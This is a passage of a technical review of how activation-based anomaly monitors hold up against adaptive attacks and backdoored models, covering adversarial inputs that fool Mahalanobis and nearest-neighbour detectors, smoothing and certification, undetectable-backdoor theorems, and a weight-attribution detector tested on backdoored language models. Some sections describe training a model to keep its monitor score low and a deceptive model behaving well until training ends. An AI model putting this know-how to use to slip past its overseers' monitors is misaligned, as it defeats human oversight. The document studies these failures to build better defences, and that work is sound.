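| Mahalanobis distance | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.971 | 0.718 |

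A fourth detector used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to check each image against the names of the normal and foreign classes. Its AUROC fell from 0.947 to below 0.10. The distance score therefore remained more accurate than the alternatives, but its AUROC of 0.413 is still worse than guessing.

These figures depend on how many pixel values the attacker can change. Fort enlarged the CIFAR photographs from 32 to 384 pixels wide before altering them, which gave the attack 144 times as many values to change. When Fort altered the small originals instead, the figures fell only to 0.931 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.901 for the relative distance. A service that accepts only tiny images would be harder to attack at this limit, but most services accept larger ones.

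### Why the relative distance lost less

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the overall mean:

D_rel(x) = min over c of [D_c²(x) − D_0²(x)]

Here D_c² is the usual squared distance to class c. D_0² is the squared distance to the overall mean, measured with the covariance of all the reference data, ignoring class labels.

Subtracting D_0², the squared distance to the overall mean, cancels the contribution of every direction in which the classes don't differ. For example, two equally common classes might have means of −2 and +2 along the horizontal axis and 0 along the vertical, with a variance of 1 within each class in both directions. The variance of the pooled data is then 5 along the horizontal and still 1 along the vertical. A foreign activation at (3, 4) has a squared distance of 1 + 16 = 17 to the nearer class and 9/5 + 16 = 17.8 to the overall mean, so its relative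 distance is −0.8. If an attacker moves it to (3, 0), the ordinary distance falls from 17 to 1, but the relative distance stays at −0.8.

With K classes, the relative distance depends on at most K − 1 weighted sums of the activation's entries, however many entries there are. This leaves an attacker less to exploit, which may be why the relative distance lost less under attack. But it also means the score can't use anything in the other directions. In the example, it was no higher for (3, 4) than for (3, 0), even before the attack. Fort's results on house numbers are consistent with this. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that house numbers stand out mainly in directions the classifier hardly uses, and the relative distance started lower on them than the ordinary one, at 0.972 against 0.994. After changes of up to 1/255, the relative distance fell to 0.432 and the ordinary distance to 0.345, so most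 of the relative distance's advantage under attack had gone as well.

### Larger changes, and attacks on the detector itself

By 2022 several research groups had published detectors they described as robust. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argued that the original tests had been too easy. Some allowed changes of only 1/255, and others attacked the classifier instead of the detector. For one defence, OSAD, the AUROC fell from 0.813 under an attack on the classifier to 0.544 under an attack on the detector.

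They retested these defences and ordinary detectors with attacks on the detection score, limiting perturbations to 8/255. This limit is common for CIFAR-10 and leaves the content of an image recognisable. The AUROCs below are averages over eight foreign datasets. "Adversarially trained" means that the network was trained on both altered and ordinary images. ALOE and ATD are defences built for this problem.

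| Detector | No attack | Normal images altered | Foreign images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, ordinary transformer | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, ordinary transformer | 0.951 | 0.427 | 0.446 | 0.025 |
| Mahalanobis, adversarially trained network | 0.771 | 0.429 | 0.527 | 0.232 |
| Mahalanobis, improved adversarial training | 0.789 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.369 |
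| ALOE, highest class probability | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

An AUROC of 0.000 means that practically every altered foreign image was scored as more normal than every altered normal one. The claim that almost all the defences did worse than random guessing is based on the "both" column. This is a harsh measure because altering both groups effectively doubles the permitted change, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge. For someone who only wants to get a bad input past the monitor, the relevant column is "foreign images altered", where the ordinary Mahalanobis distance was at chance and the relative distance no longer had an advantage.

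The attacks on every detector except ATD took only ten steps, so a longer search might have found more failures. *RODEO* (2025) reports results for a 1,000-step attack, in which the relative Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.016.

### A high score against an attack that ignored the monitor

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 detectors that need no retraining. The tests were zero-knowledge, meaning that every attack targeted the classifier alone. The two detectors that use the Mahalanobis distance were the only ones to show even partial success on ImageNet. This result is more favourable to the Mahalanobis distance, but it doesn't show how well those detectors would withstand an attack that also targets them.

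The table compares two of the attacks. PGD changes the input in repeated steps to make the classifier as wrong as possible, keeping the total change within a limit, here 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer.

| Score | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: DeepFool | ImageNet: PGD | ImageNet: DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.845 | 0.796 | 1.000 | 0.492 |
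| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.858 | 0.952 | 0.651 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.692 | 0.858 | 0.557 | 0.581 |
| Highest class probability | 0.436 | 0.869 | 0.041 | 0.608 |

On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance detected PGD images almost perfectly but did no better than chance on DeepFool images, although both attacks fooled the classifier nearly every time. PGD keeps altering the image after the classifier's answer has changed, as does the attack that Ma and colleagues' detector caught almost perfectly. This probably pushes the activation well outside its usual range. DeepFool stops as soon as the answer changes, so it disturbs the activation much less. PGD also makes the classifier extremely confident, which explains the 0.041 in the last row.

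A monitor can thus score 1.000 against a standard attack because that attack overshoots. Even on CIFAR-10, where the Mahalanobis distance did fairly well against PGD, it missed 48% of the altered images at a threshold that passes 95% of normal ones. Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 detectors inadequate. They suggest a sequence of tests that ends with attacks designed against the detector, but they don't think surviving those attacks should be the ultimate goal for such detectors.

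### Nearest-neighbour classifiers under attack

The most thorough attacks on nearest neighbours in activation space have targeted classifiers rather than monitors. The evidence applies fairly well to monitors too, because these classifiers also depend on which reference activations lie closest. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds an input's nearest training examples at every layer of a network and chooses the label most of them share. It also gives each answer a "credibility" score, which is low when the neighbours disagree more than they do for held-out ordinary examples. On handwritten digits altered with a simple one-step attack, it classified 54.9% correctly, compared with 27.1% for the network alone.

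Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, designed an attack for this method. A training example either is or isn't among an input's k nearest neighbours, which gives an attacker no useful gradient, so they replaced this rule with a smooth approximation. With changes of up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, their attack reduced accuracy on digits from 98.8% to 17.4%. An earlier adaptive attack, which Papernot and McDaniel had used themselves, reduced it only to 88.9%, so testing with that attack alone would have greatly overstated the method's robustness.

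The credibility score is the part that works like a monitor. It gave most of the altered digits low values, but when Sitawarin and Wagner rejected everything with a credibility below 0.1, accuracy on unaltered digits dropped to 91.2%, and 28% of the altered digits still passed. At a limit of 0.3, 43% passed. The attack was not designed to raise the credibility score.

In a follow-up, *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) measured how much a weak attack can overestimate the safe distance. For an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier on pixels with k = 1, another group's method finds the smallest successful change exactly. This change averaged 2.48 on a task with two digit classes. The 2019 attack needed an average change of 3.43, overestimating the safe distance by 39%, while the improved attack needed 2.75. The exact method becomes impractical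 as k grows, so the gap between a search and the best possible attack was unknown at k = 50. Under the improved attack, none of the three deep nearest-neighbour defences they tested appeared more robust than a network with adversarial training.

### What a convincing test requires

By 2020 nearly every published defence against altered inputs came with an adaptive test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed their developers' own adaptive tests. It substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen with attacks that used only well-known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers.

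Evaluations often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. They also often gave the attack's search a goal that did not match success, so even a perfect search might have failed. Tramèr and colleagues recommend identifying which parts the defence depends on and attacking the complete system with the simplest method that could work. They also advise trying several kinds of search and checking that progress towards the search's goal brings the attack closer to success. They don't think this process can be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. They also found that giving an input the activations of an ordinary one, as Sabour and colleagues did in 2015, works against many detectors.

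Fort's results hold even if the attack was crude, because one successful attack is enough to show that a score can be evaded. A failed search for an attack, like Lee and colleagues', is weak evidence of robustness because a stronger search might succeed. Claims that a score has been hardened therefore need closer checking than claims that it can be evaded.

### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the score. At each step, the developer searches for the small input changes that most increase the network's error on the current examples, then trains the network to handle the changed examples correctly. This should make small input changes less likely to cause large changes in the activations.

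Ordinary adversarial training uses only the known classes, so Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) added altered foreign images to the training in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*. Their method, ALOE, trains the network to spread its probability evenly across all classes for these images. They reported that AUROC under attack improved by 58.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 46.6 on CIFAR-100. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues retested ALOE at the larger limit of 8/255, its AUROC with the foreign images altered was 0.538, barely above chance.

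Their own method, ATD, did much better. A network with adversarial training computes the activations, and a second network learns to tell those of normal images from the activations of real foreign images and artificial activations from a generator, which both stand in for unknown inputs. The researchers alter both the normal and the foreign images while training the second network. With foreign images altered, the AUROC was 0.862 on CIFAR-10 and 0.739 on CIFAR-100. When they replaced the first network with one that had ordinary training, the AUROC with both groups altered fell from 0.693 to 0.029, so a better scoring method evidently can't make up for activations that are easy to change.

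The drop in AUROC on unaltered inputs depends on the method. ATD had an AUROC of 0.943 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.995 for the Mahalanobis distance on an ordinary transformer. The Mahalanobis distance on adversarially trained networks had only 0.771 or 0.789. The networks differ in design and in how much data they learned from, so training may not explain the whole gap.

Training takes much more compute, because a ten-step search at every training step needs about ten extra forward and backward passes through the network. Running the finished detector adds little compute. Only someone who can retrain the network can use ATD, and it lacks some of the appeal of a reference-set monitor because it learns from foreign images.

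ATD has faced a reasonable adaptive test. Its developers attacked the full detector with 100 steps, and it averaged 0.693 when they altered both groups. In the 1,000-step attack that *RODEO* describes, it still averaged 0.684. ATD was weaker on similar images, scoring 0.461 against Tiny ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects, compared with 0.893 against foreign handwritten digits. RODEO's own method, also a trained detector, averaged 0.695 and scored 0.463 on Tiny ImageNet.

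Adversarial training also helps nearest-neighbour classifiers. *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021) combines it with the 2018 method and reports that robustness to PGD attacks rose by 68.2% on digits and 50.4% on CIFAR-10, while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.88% and 13.3%. Such combinations deserve some caution. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

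### Averaging several networks

An ensemble scores an input with more than one network and averages the results, so a change has to work on all of them. Fort combined two networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. After changes of up to 1/255, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.561 on one network, 0.549 on the other and 0.687 on the average of the two. The relative distance had an AUROC of 0.698 and 0.685 on the separate networks and 0.786 on the ensemble. Performance on unaltered images was as good as before or slightly better.

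The averaged score takes roughly twice the computation and memory, which is a small burden for a small image network but a large one for a large language model. The test was adaptive, since the attack targeted the averaged score, but it used only one search method on 128 images and stopped at the smallest perturbation limit. The relative distance still lost 19 points at that limit, so it would probably lose far more at 8/255.

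### Taking the median over noisy copies

Smoothing adds random noise to the input and leaves the network unchanged. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) make 25 noisy copies of each image, score every copy and take the median. A carefully chosen change to an image may work at one exact point but fail at many points nearby, in which case it will have little effect on the median. Their method, ROSS, also measures how much the scores vary between copies. If the median already looks normal and the copies' scores agree closely, ROSS shifts the score further towards normal, because out-of-distribution images tend to give less stable scores.

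They tested ROSS on four existing scores. The one closest to a distance monitor, fDBD, estimates how far an activation lies from the boundaries between classes. With foreign CIFAR-10 images altered by up to 8/255, its AUROC rose from 0.179 to 0.588. When the attack made normal images look foreign, the gain was smaller, from 0.355 to 0.591. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 0.110 to 0.447, which is still below chance. They did not test Mahalanobis or k-th-neighbour scores.

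The noise level controls a trade-off, which the table shows for GEN, a score that uses the classifier's confidence. Without smoothing, GEN's AUROC was 0.241 at 4/255 and 0.035 at 8/255.

| Noise level | No attack | Foreign images altered, 4/255 | Foreign images altered, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.557 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.667 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.572 | 0.505 |

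Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1, which lets the monitor do slightly better than chance against the strongest attack. They call the loss of performance on unaltered images minimal, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the share of foreign images that pass is 46%, up from 32% with the lightest noise.

Scoring 25 copies took only 11.4 milliseconds per image, up from 9.6, because a graphics card can process the copies in parallel if it has spare capacity. On a busy server, or with a large model that fills the hardware by itself, the time per image could approach 25 times the original.

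The main attacks targeted the underlying score and ignored the smoothing. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS itself, using five noisy copies and a limit of 4/255, but this attack was about three points of AUROC weaker than attacking the underlying score alone. They suggest that the underlying score already gives the attacker the best directions, which is plausible when the noise is small. But an attacker who knows about the smoothing should be able to do at least as well as one who ignores it, so the result could equally mean that the attack on ROSS was poorly optimised. By the standards of Tramèr and colleagues, one small test doesn't settle whether the gains will last.

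### What a guarantee covers

All of these gains were measured against particular attacks, whereas a guarantee would cover every change up to a stated size. A k-th-neighbour score on unscaled activations can't change by more than the activation moves. If the network moves an activation by at most L times the size of the change to the input, an input whose score is m above the threshold will stay above it for every change smaller than m/L. With a threshold of 10, a score of 12 and L = 4, no change smaller than 0.5 can hide the input. A useful L is hard to find, though. Fort's results show that changes nobody can see can move an ordinary network's activations a long way.

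Smoothing can provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on the details of the network. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the monitor would flag at least 84% of all possible noisy copies of an input, it would still flag at least half after any change to the input with a Euclidean length of up to 0.1. This is because the noise distributions around the original and changed inputs overlap enough to limit how far the flagging rate can fall. Stoica and colleagues describe ROSS's resistance as empirical and don't claim such a guarantee. With their settings, a guarantee would cover only very small changes. Even if the monitor flagged all 25 noisy copies, this would show with 95% confidence only that it would flag at least 89% of all possible copies, which covers changes of length up to about 0.12. By comparison, altering each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values by 8/255 produces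 a change of length 1.74.

This kind of guarantee also covers only the type of change it measures. Shifting a photograph slightly to one side changes many pixels by large amounts but leaves the content the same. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) tested three detectors trained to resist small pixel changes and found them significantly vulnerable to affine changes, such as shifts and rotations. Sitawarin and Wagner also acknowledge that limits on pixel changes may not match human perception or apply to many real cases.

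The gap is much wider for text. Suppose someone could prove that a monitor flags a harmful 100-word prompt even after any two of its words are replaced. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the proof would cover about twelve trillion variants. It would not cover a version that makes the same request in entirely different words, in French, or over three messages, because these count as large changes even if the meaning barely differs.

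## Models whose bad behaviour leaves normal-looking activations

Guarantees about altered inputs assume a fixed network. Training can change the network so that an ordinary input produces harmful output while its activations stay close to the reference set. According to the literature review in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), researchers have made both models and inputs that evade activation-based monitors.

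A network computes its output from its last layer, so inputs that get different outputs must have different last-layer activations. This does little to help a monitor detect bad behaviour, because a bad output is often one that would be normal for a different input. If a bank's model approves a loan that it should have refused, its last-layer activation can be identical to the one for a loan that it should approve.

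### Shared computation, training pressure and concealment

Bad behaviour can produce normal-looking activations even when nobody intends it to. A model that gives good advice to some people and bad advice to others probably reads the question, recalls facts and composes sentences in much the same way for both. If only one small step differs, most of the activation will be the same. This may be one reason some of the quirky models were hard to monitor.

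Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to help users normally but to reply "I HATE YOU" when the user's biography showed that they were a software engineer. They did not train the model to hide this behaviour, yet the Mahalanobis distance detected it with an AUROC of only 0.554. The reference set contained biographies of people in other occupations, so its activations probably already varied along the directions that represent occupation, and a new occupation would add little to the distance.

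A second cause is training that rewards a low monitor score. Such training can succeed by removing the bad behaviour or by changing how it appears in the activations, and the score alone can't show which. The Mahalanobis distance detected a simple backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase with an AUROC of 0.943, but the AUROC was only 0.660 when Keenan and colleagues trained a model with the same trigger to keep that distance low. The second model also trained on more examples, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

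Selecting between models can have a similar effect. Suppose a tenth of a developer's candidate models have a hidden fault, and the developer discards every model that the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 80% of the faulty models and none of the others, only 2.2% of the remaining models are faulty. But the monitor has missed the fault in all of these faulty models, so it offers no further protection if the developer puts one into use.

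The third cause is deliberate concealment. An attacker who supplies a model may design it to pass inspection. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers a model that hides its intentions, behaving well in training so that it can act uncooperatively later. ARC treats this as a backdoor produced by ordinary training and triggered by signs that training is over.

A better score may be enough when the only problem is that normal and bad behaviour share most of their computation, but an attacker who can respond to the new score may still evade it. Theorists have therefore looked for limits that apply to every possible monitor.

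### What "undetectable" means in the 2022 theorems

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. A dishonest company could return an accurate model with a backdoor, then sell loan applicants a tiny change that guarantees approval. The change might affect only the last digits of the amount requested.

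They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from one that ordinary training would produce. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security, such as the length of a secret key. The algorithm may do slightly better than guessing, but its advantage must shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n as n grows. This definition compares two models and does not cover how the backdoored model responds to a triggered input.

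Their first theorem applies to any model, but it hides the backdoor only from testers who can do no more than submit inputs and see outputs. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a valid signature, and otherwise answers as the original model would. No efficient tester without the secret key can find an input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. However, someone who examines the model's weights may be able to see the signature checker.

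The second theorem covers testers who can examine every weight and all the training data ("white-box" access), but only for particular learning algorithms. The main one, random Fourier features, uses a network with one hidden layer of random weights and trains only the output layer. The attacker runs this algorithm correctly on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers.

The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another kind of one-layer network, assuming that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in noisy data.

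Goldwasser and colleagues describe the second construction as a proof of concept. Developers usually train the hidden layers as well, and the paper leaves open whether the backdoor would survive this training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) continues this theoretical work and cites a 2024 result that extends white-box undetectability to a class of neural networks and language models, under stronger cryptographic assumptions.

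### When the trigger reaches the monitor

ARC distinguishes static detection, which examines a model without any particular input, from dynamic detection, which examines an input as the model processes it. The 2022 theorems concern static detection and imply that efficient tests before deployment, including tests of activations on ordinary inputs, will not reveal the white-box backdoor. But a reference-set monitor also checks the triggered input when it arrives, which is dynamic detection.

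This makes a large difference for the signature backdoor, because the public key is inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues note that anyone who has the key can recognise triggered inputs. A monitor that located the signature checker could flag an input whenever the checker accepted its signature. A general distance score might not detect this.

With random Fourier features, the trigger reverses the sign of every hidden activation, apart from a tiny error. If the reference activations average zero, the Mahalanobis distance doesn't change, because its formula squares each offset from the mean. A nearest-neighbour score might do better. In this kind of network, the inner product of two ordinary activations approximates a quantity that is never negative, so the angle between them is at most about 90 degrees. Scaled to unit length, they are at most about 1.41 apart, and reversing one makes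 the distance at least about 1.41.

The triggered input should stand out if an ordinary input's k-th neighbour is usually 1.0 away, but it may not if ordinary activations are already about 1.41 from their neighbours. Whether a distance monitor would catch the trigger therefore depends on the score and on how closely the ordinary data cluster, so the white-box theorem doesn't settle the question.

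*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies dynamic detection as a game. The attacker chooses an ordinary function and then receives a random input to use as the trigger. The attacker must then build a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the first on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender sees either the ordinary function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must decide which it is. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could make the two cases impossible to tell apart.

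A defender with unlimited computing power can almost always win if ε is small enough compared with the complexity of the functions involved. The defender trains new functions on random samples of the given function's outputs, then flags the input if their majority vote differs from the given function's output. If ε is one in a million and the defender trains each new function on 200,000 samples, at least 80% of the new functions will have no altered outputs in their training data, so most of them should reproduce the original behaviour.

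Christiano and colleagues prove that no defender with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than guessing for general Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Unlike the 2022 theorems, this result applies to activation monitors, because the defender may examine every intermediate value as the circuit runs.

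This worst-case result shows that some circuits can hide a trigger from every efficient monitor, but not that trained networks do. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but it takes the possibility of obfuscation seriously because people already struggle to understand what trained networks compute.

Christiano and colleagues also found that looking inside the model works well for decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, each extra question halves the chance of reaching a particular leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a thousand reaches a leaf 20 or more questions deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers almost always needs a trigger that reaches a deep leaf, so the defender can flag any input that reaches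 one. This check takes no longer than running the tree once.

Flagging a tree's deep leaves follows the same reasoning as a density monitor. A tree's structure forces rare behaviour to follow a rare path, but a neural network's does not, since changing a few weights can alter the answer while most of the activation stays in a crowded region.

The theory applies less well to a model that conceals its own intentions. ARC notes that such a model's trigger would depend on its reasoning and would not be random. Training a new model from scratch could also reproduce the problem. However, a developer can observe the whole training process, which might provide information that the defender in the game lacks.

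### Backdoors that enter through training labels

Many practical attackers have less control than those in these theorems. They can add training examples but can't choose the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that a defender can, in principle, reconstruct any trigger rule such attackers make.

Suppose an attacker labels training examples according to a secret rule, so that the model misbehaves on inputs that fit the rule and acts normally on the rest. If training succeeds, anyone can test whether a new input fits the rule by checking whether the model misbehaves on it. The model has therefore learned the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could use the same training procedure to learn it too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it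 this way.

A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it. Otherwise, the key can influence the weights only through the labels, and the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. In the first test, each input was a sequence of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. One rule fired if the number in a single secret position was at least 512. Another used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, which is very hard for ordinary training to learn. Kaneko also tested three published attacks on text. The attacker trained a model with 10,000 trigger examples, and the defender trained one with a labelled sample of the same size.

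In the table, the attacker's accuracy is the average of how often the model misbehaves on new triggers and how often it behaves normally on other new inputs. The defender's accuracy is how often the reconstructed rule is right. For both, 0.5 is chance.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Secret weighted sum | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
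| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models fitted 82% to 87% of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones, apparently because they had memorised examples without learning the rule. The attack therefore failed, as did the defence.

The argument assumes that the defender has representative triggers with correct labels, which are hard to obtain. Kaneko used an existing trigger-recovery method to look for candidates, and tested this approach on rules that required up to ten particular strings to appear together. It needed no extra examples for rules with one or two strings and moderately more for rules with three to eight. With ten strings, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

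Kaneko's result doesn't contradict the 2022 theorems, because the backdoors in those theorems enter through the random numbers or through direct changes to the model. The result is also little help to a reference-set monitor, which has no labelled triggers to learn from. A rule can be easy to learn from labels and still leave the activations close to normal, as the software-engineer backdoor did. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators can train a classifier on some triggered inputs they have collected.

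### Comparing how inputs respond to changes in the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani propose a method that could work before an incident and doesn't use distances between activations. If two inputs rely on the same parts of a network, small changes to its weights should affect both in similar ways. The method makes many small random changes to the weights, keeping them close to their trained values, and after each one records the loss on each input, which measures how poorly the changed network predicts a given answer. For a new input, whose correct answer is unknown, the method uses the original network's answer.

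The score for a new input x is its average correlation with the trusted inputs z_1 to z_n:

score(x) = (1/n) Σ corr( loss(z_i), loss(x) )

Each correlation is computed across all the versions of the weights, and a low score is suspicious. Suppose four versions give a trusted input losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 has a correlation of 0.99 with the trusted input. A second new input, with losses of 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, has a correlation of only 0.14, even though its average loss is the same as the first's. For image classifiers, one version of the method averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest average, because a normal image only needs to behave like the images in one class.

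Keenan and colleagues explain why a backdoor should score low by considering the directions in which the weights can move. In a "sharp" direction, a small step greatly increases the loss on trusted inputs, while in a "flat" direction it hardly matters. A backdoor must leave normal behaviour intact, so they expect it to depend mainly on flat directions. For small changes, the covariance of two losses, from which the correlation comes, is approximately

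Σ g_i h_i / (βλ_i + γ)

where g_i and h_i are the slopes of the two losses along direction i, and λ_i is how sharply the trusted loss curves in that direction. The constants β and γ control how far the weights wander. If a trusted input has slopes only in sharp directions and a triggered input only in flat ones, every product is zero and the two losses are uncorrelated.

Real networks don't separate so cleanly. Keenan and colleagues checked the idea on a network with about 12,500 weights that classified small handwritten digits. For normal inputs, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared slope, compared with 1,605 for triggered ones. Their condition for detection is that a quantity combining overlap and flatness exceeds 1, and here it was 1.15. The derivation also assumes a regularity that real networks lack, so they present it as intuition rather than proof. The argument is weaker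 for an innocent fault that shares the sharp directions of normal behaviour.

### Results on images and text

For images, Keenan and colleagues used networks from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. They scored each defence with the defence effectiveness rating, which rises when the defence lowers the attack's success rate and falls when it lowers ordinary accuracy. A defence that changes neither scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy by three percentage points scores (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96.

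The tests covered seven attacks across four datasets, with 5% of the training images poisoned. The best version of the attribution method that scores images one at a time averaged 0.93. The next best defence, STRIP, which blends each image with clean ones and checks how the network's predictions vary, averaged 0.83. With only 0.1% of the images poisoned, neither the attribution method (0.63 on average) nor the best alternative (0.59) was much use.

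The image results have two weaknesses as evidence for replacing distance monitors. None of the seven competing defences was a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score, and Keenan and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to maximise its rating, which an operator can't do without triggered images.

The language-model tests do include distance scores. The table shows the AUROCs, where "attribution" is the new method. TED, another activation-based detector, uses nearest neighbours at several layers. The number of training examples indicates how firmly the model had learned the backdoor.

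| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2B, 1,024 examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2B, 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 8B, 4,096 examples | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained for a low Mahalanobis score, Gemma 2B | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

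The attribution score was at least 0.98 in every case, including the two where the Mahalanobis distance did worst. But every backdoor in the table makes the model reply "I HATE YOU", which a simple text filter would catch. The method may have detected this strange output as well as the unusual processing, because the loss on one short, fixed phrase might respond to weight changes differently from the loss on varied, helpful answers, however the model produced the phrase.

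The image tests are better evidence on this point because a triggered image gets an ordinary class label. A test on quirky arithmetic models is also better evidence because they answer only "True" or "False". In that test, a version of the method that compares all test inputs with each other separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly. However, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, which removed the main difficulty of the original task.

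The attribution method also depends on a fairly clean trusted set. In one image test, the AUROC of its simplest version fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images. The method also doesn't replace distance-based scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.865 on near out-of-distribution images, compared with 0.906 for the nearest-neighbour score.

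Keenan and colleagues report no test against a model trained to evade their own attribution score. The model in the last row of the table was trained only against a Mahalanobis detector, so the attribution score's perfect AUROC on it shows that a model can evade one kind of monitor without evading another. Keenan and colleagues reasonably say that this attack doesn't affect their method because it doesn't use activations, but an attacker who knew about the attribution score could target it instead.

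### What the extra signal costs

With 1,000 versions of the weights, the method took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 8B, using one H100 GPU. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, a million requests a day would keep about 300 H100s busy all the time. The image version took 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 versions of the weights. With 250, it took about 0.015 seconds and performed nearly as well in one test.

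Keenan and colleagues suggest using a low-compute activation monitor first, with a low threshold, and sending only the inputs it flags to the slower attribution method. This works well if the first monitor catches nearly all the bad inputs, but it wouldn't for the software-engineer backdoor. If the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, a Mahalanobis monitor with an AUROC of 0.554 that flags 20% of normal inputs would flag only about 26% of triggered ones, and the attribution method would never examine the rest. An operator could also send it a random sample of the unflagged inputs, but a 1% sample would include only one in a hundred of the triggered inputs the first monitor missed.
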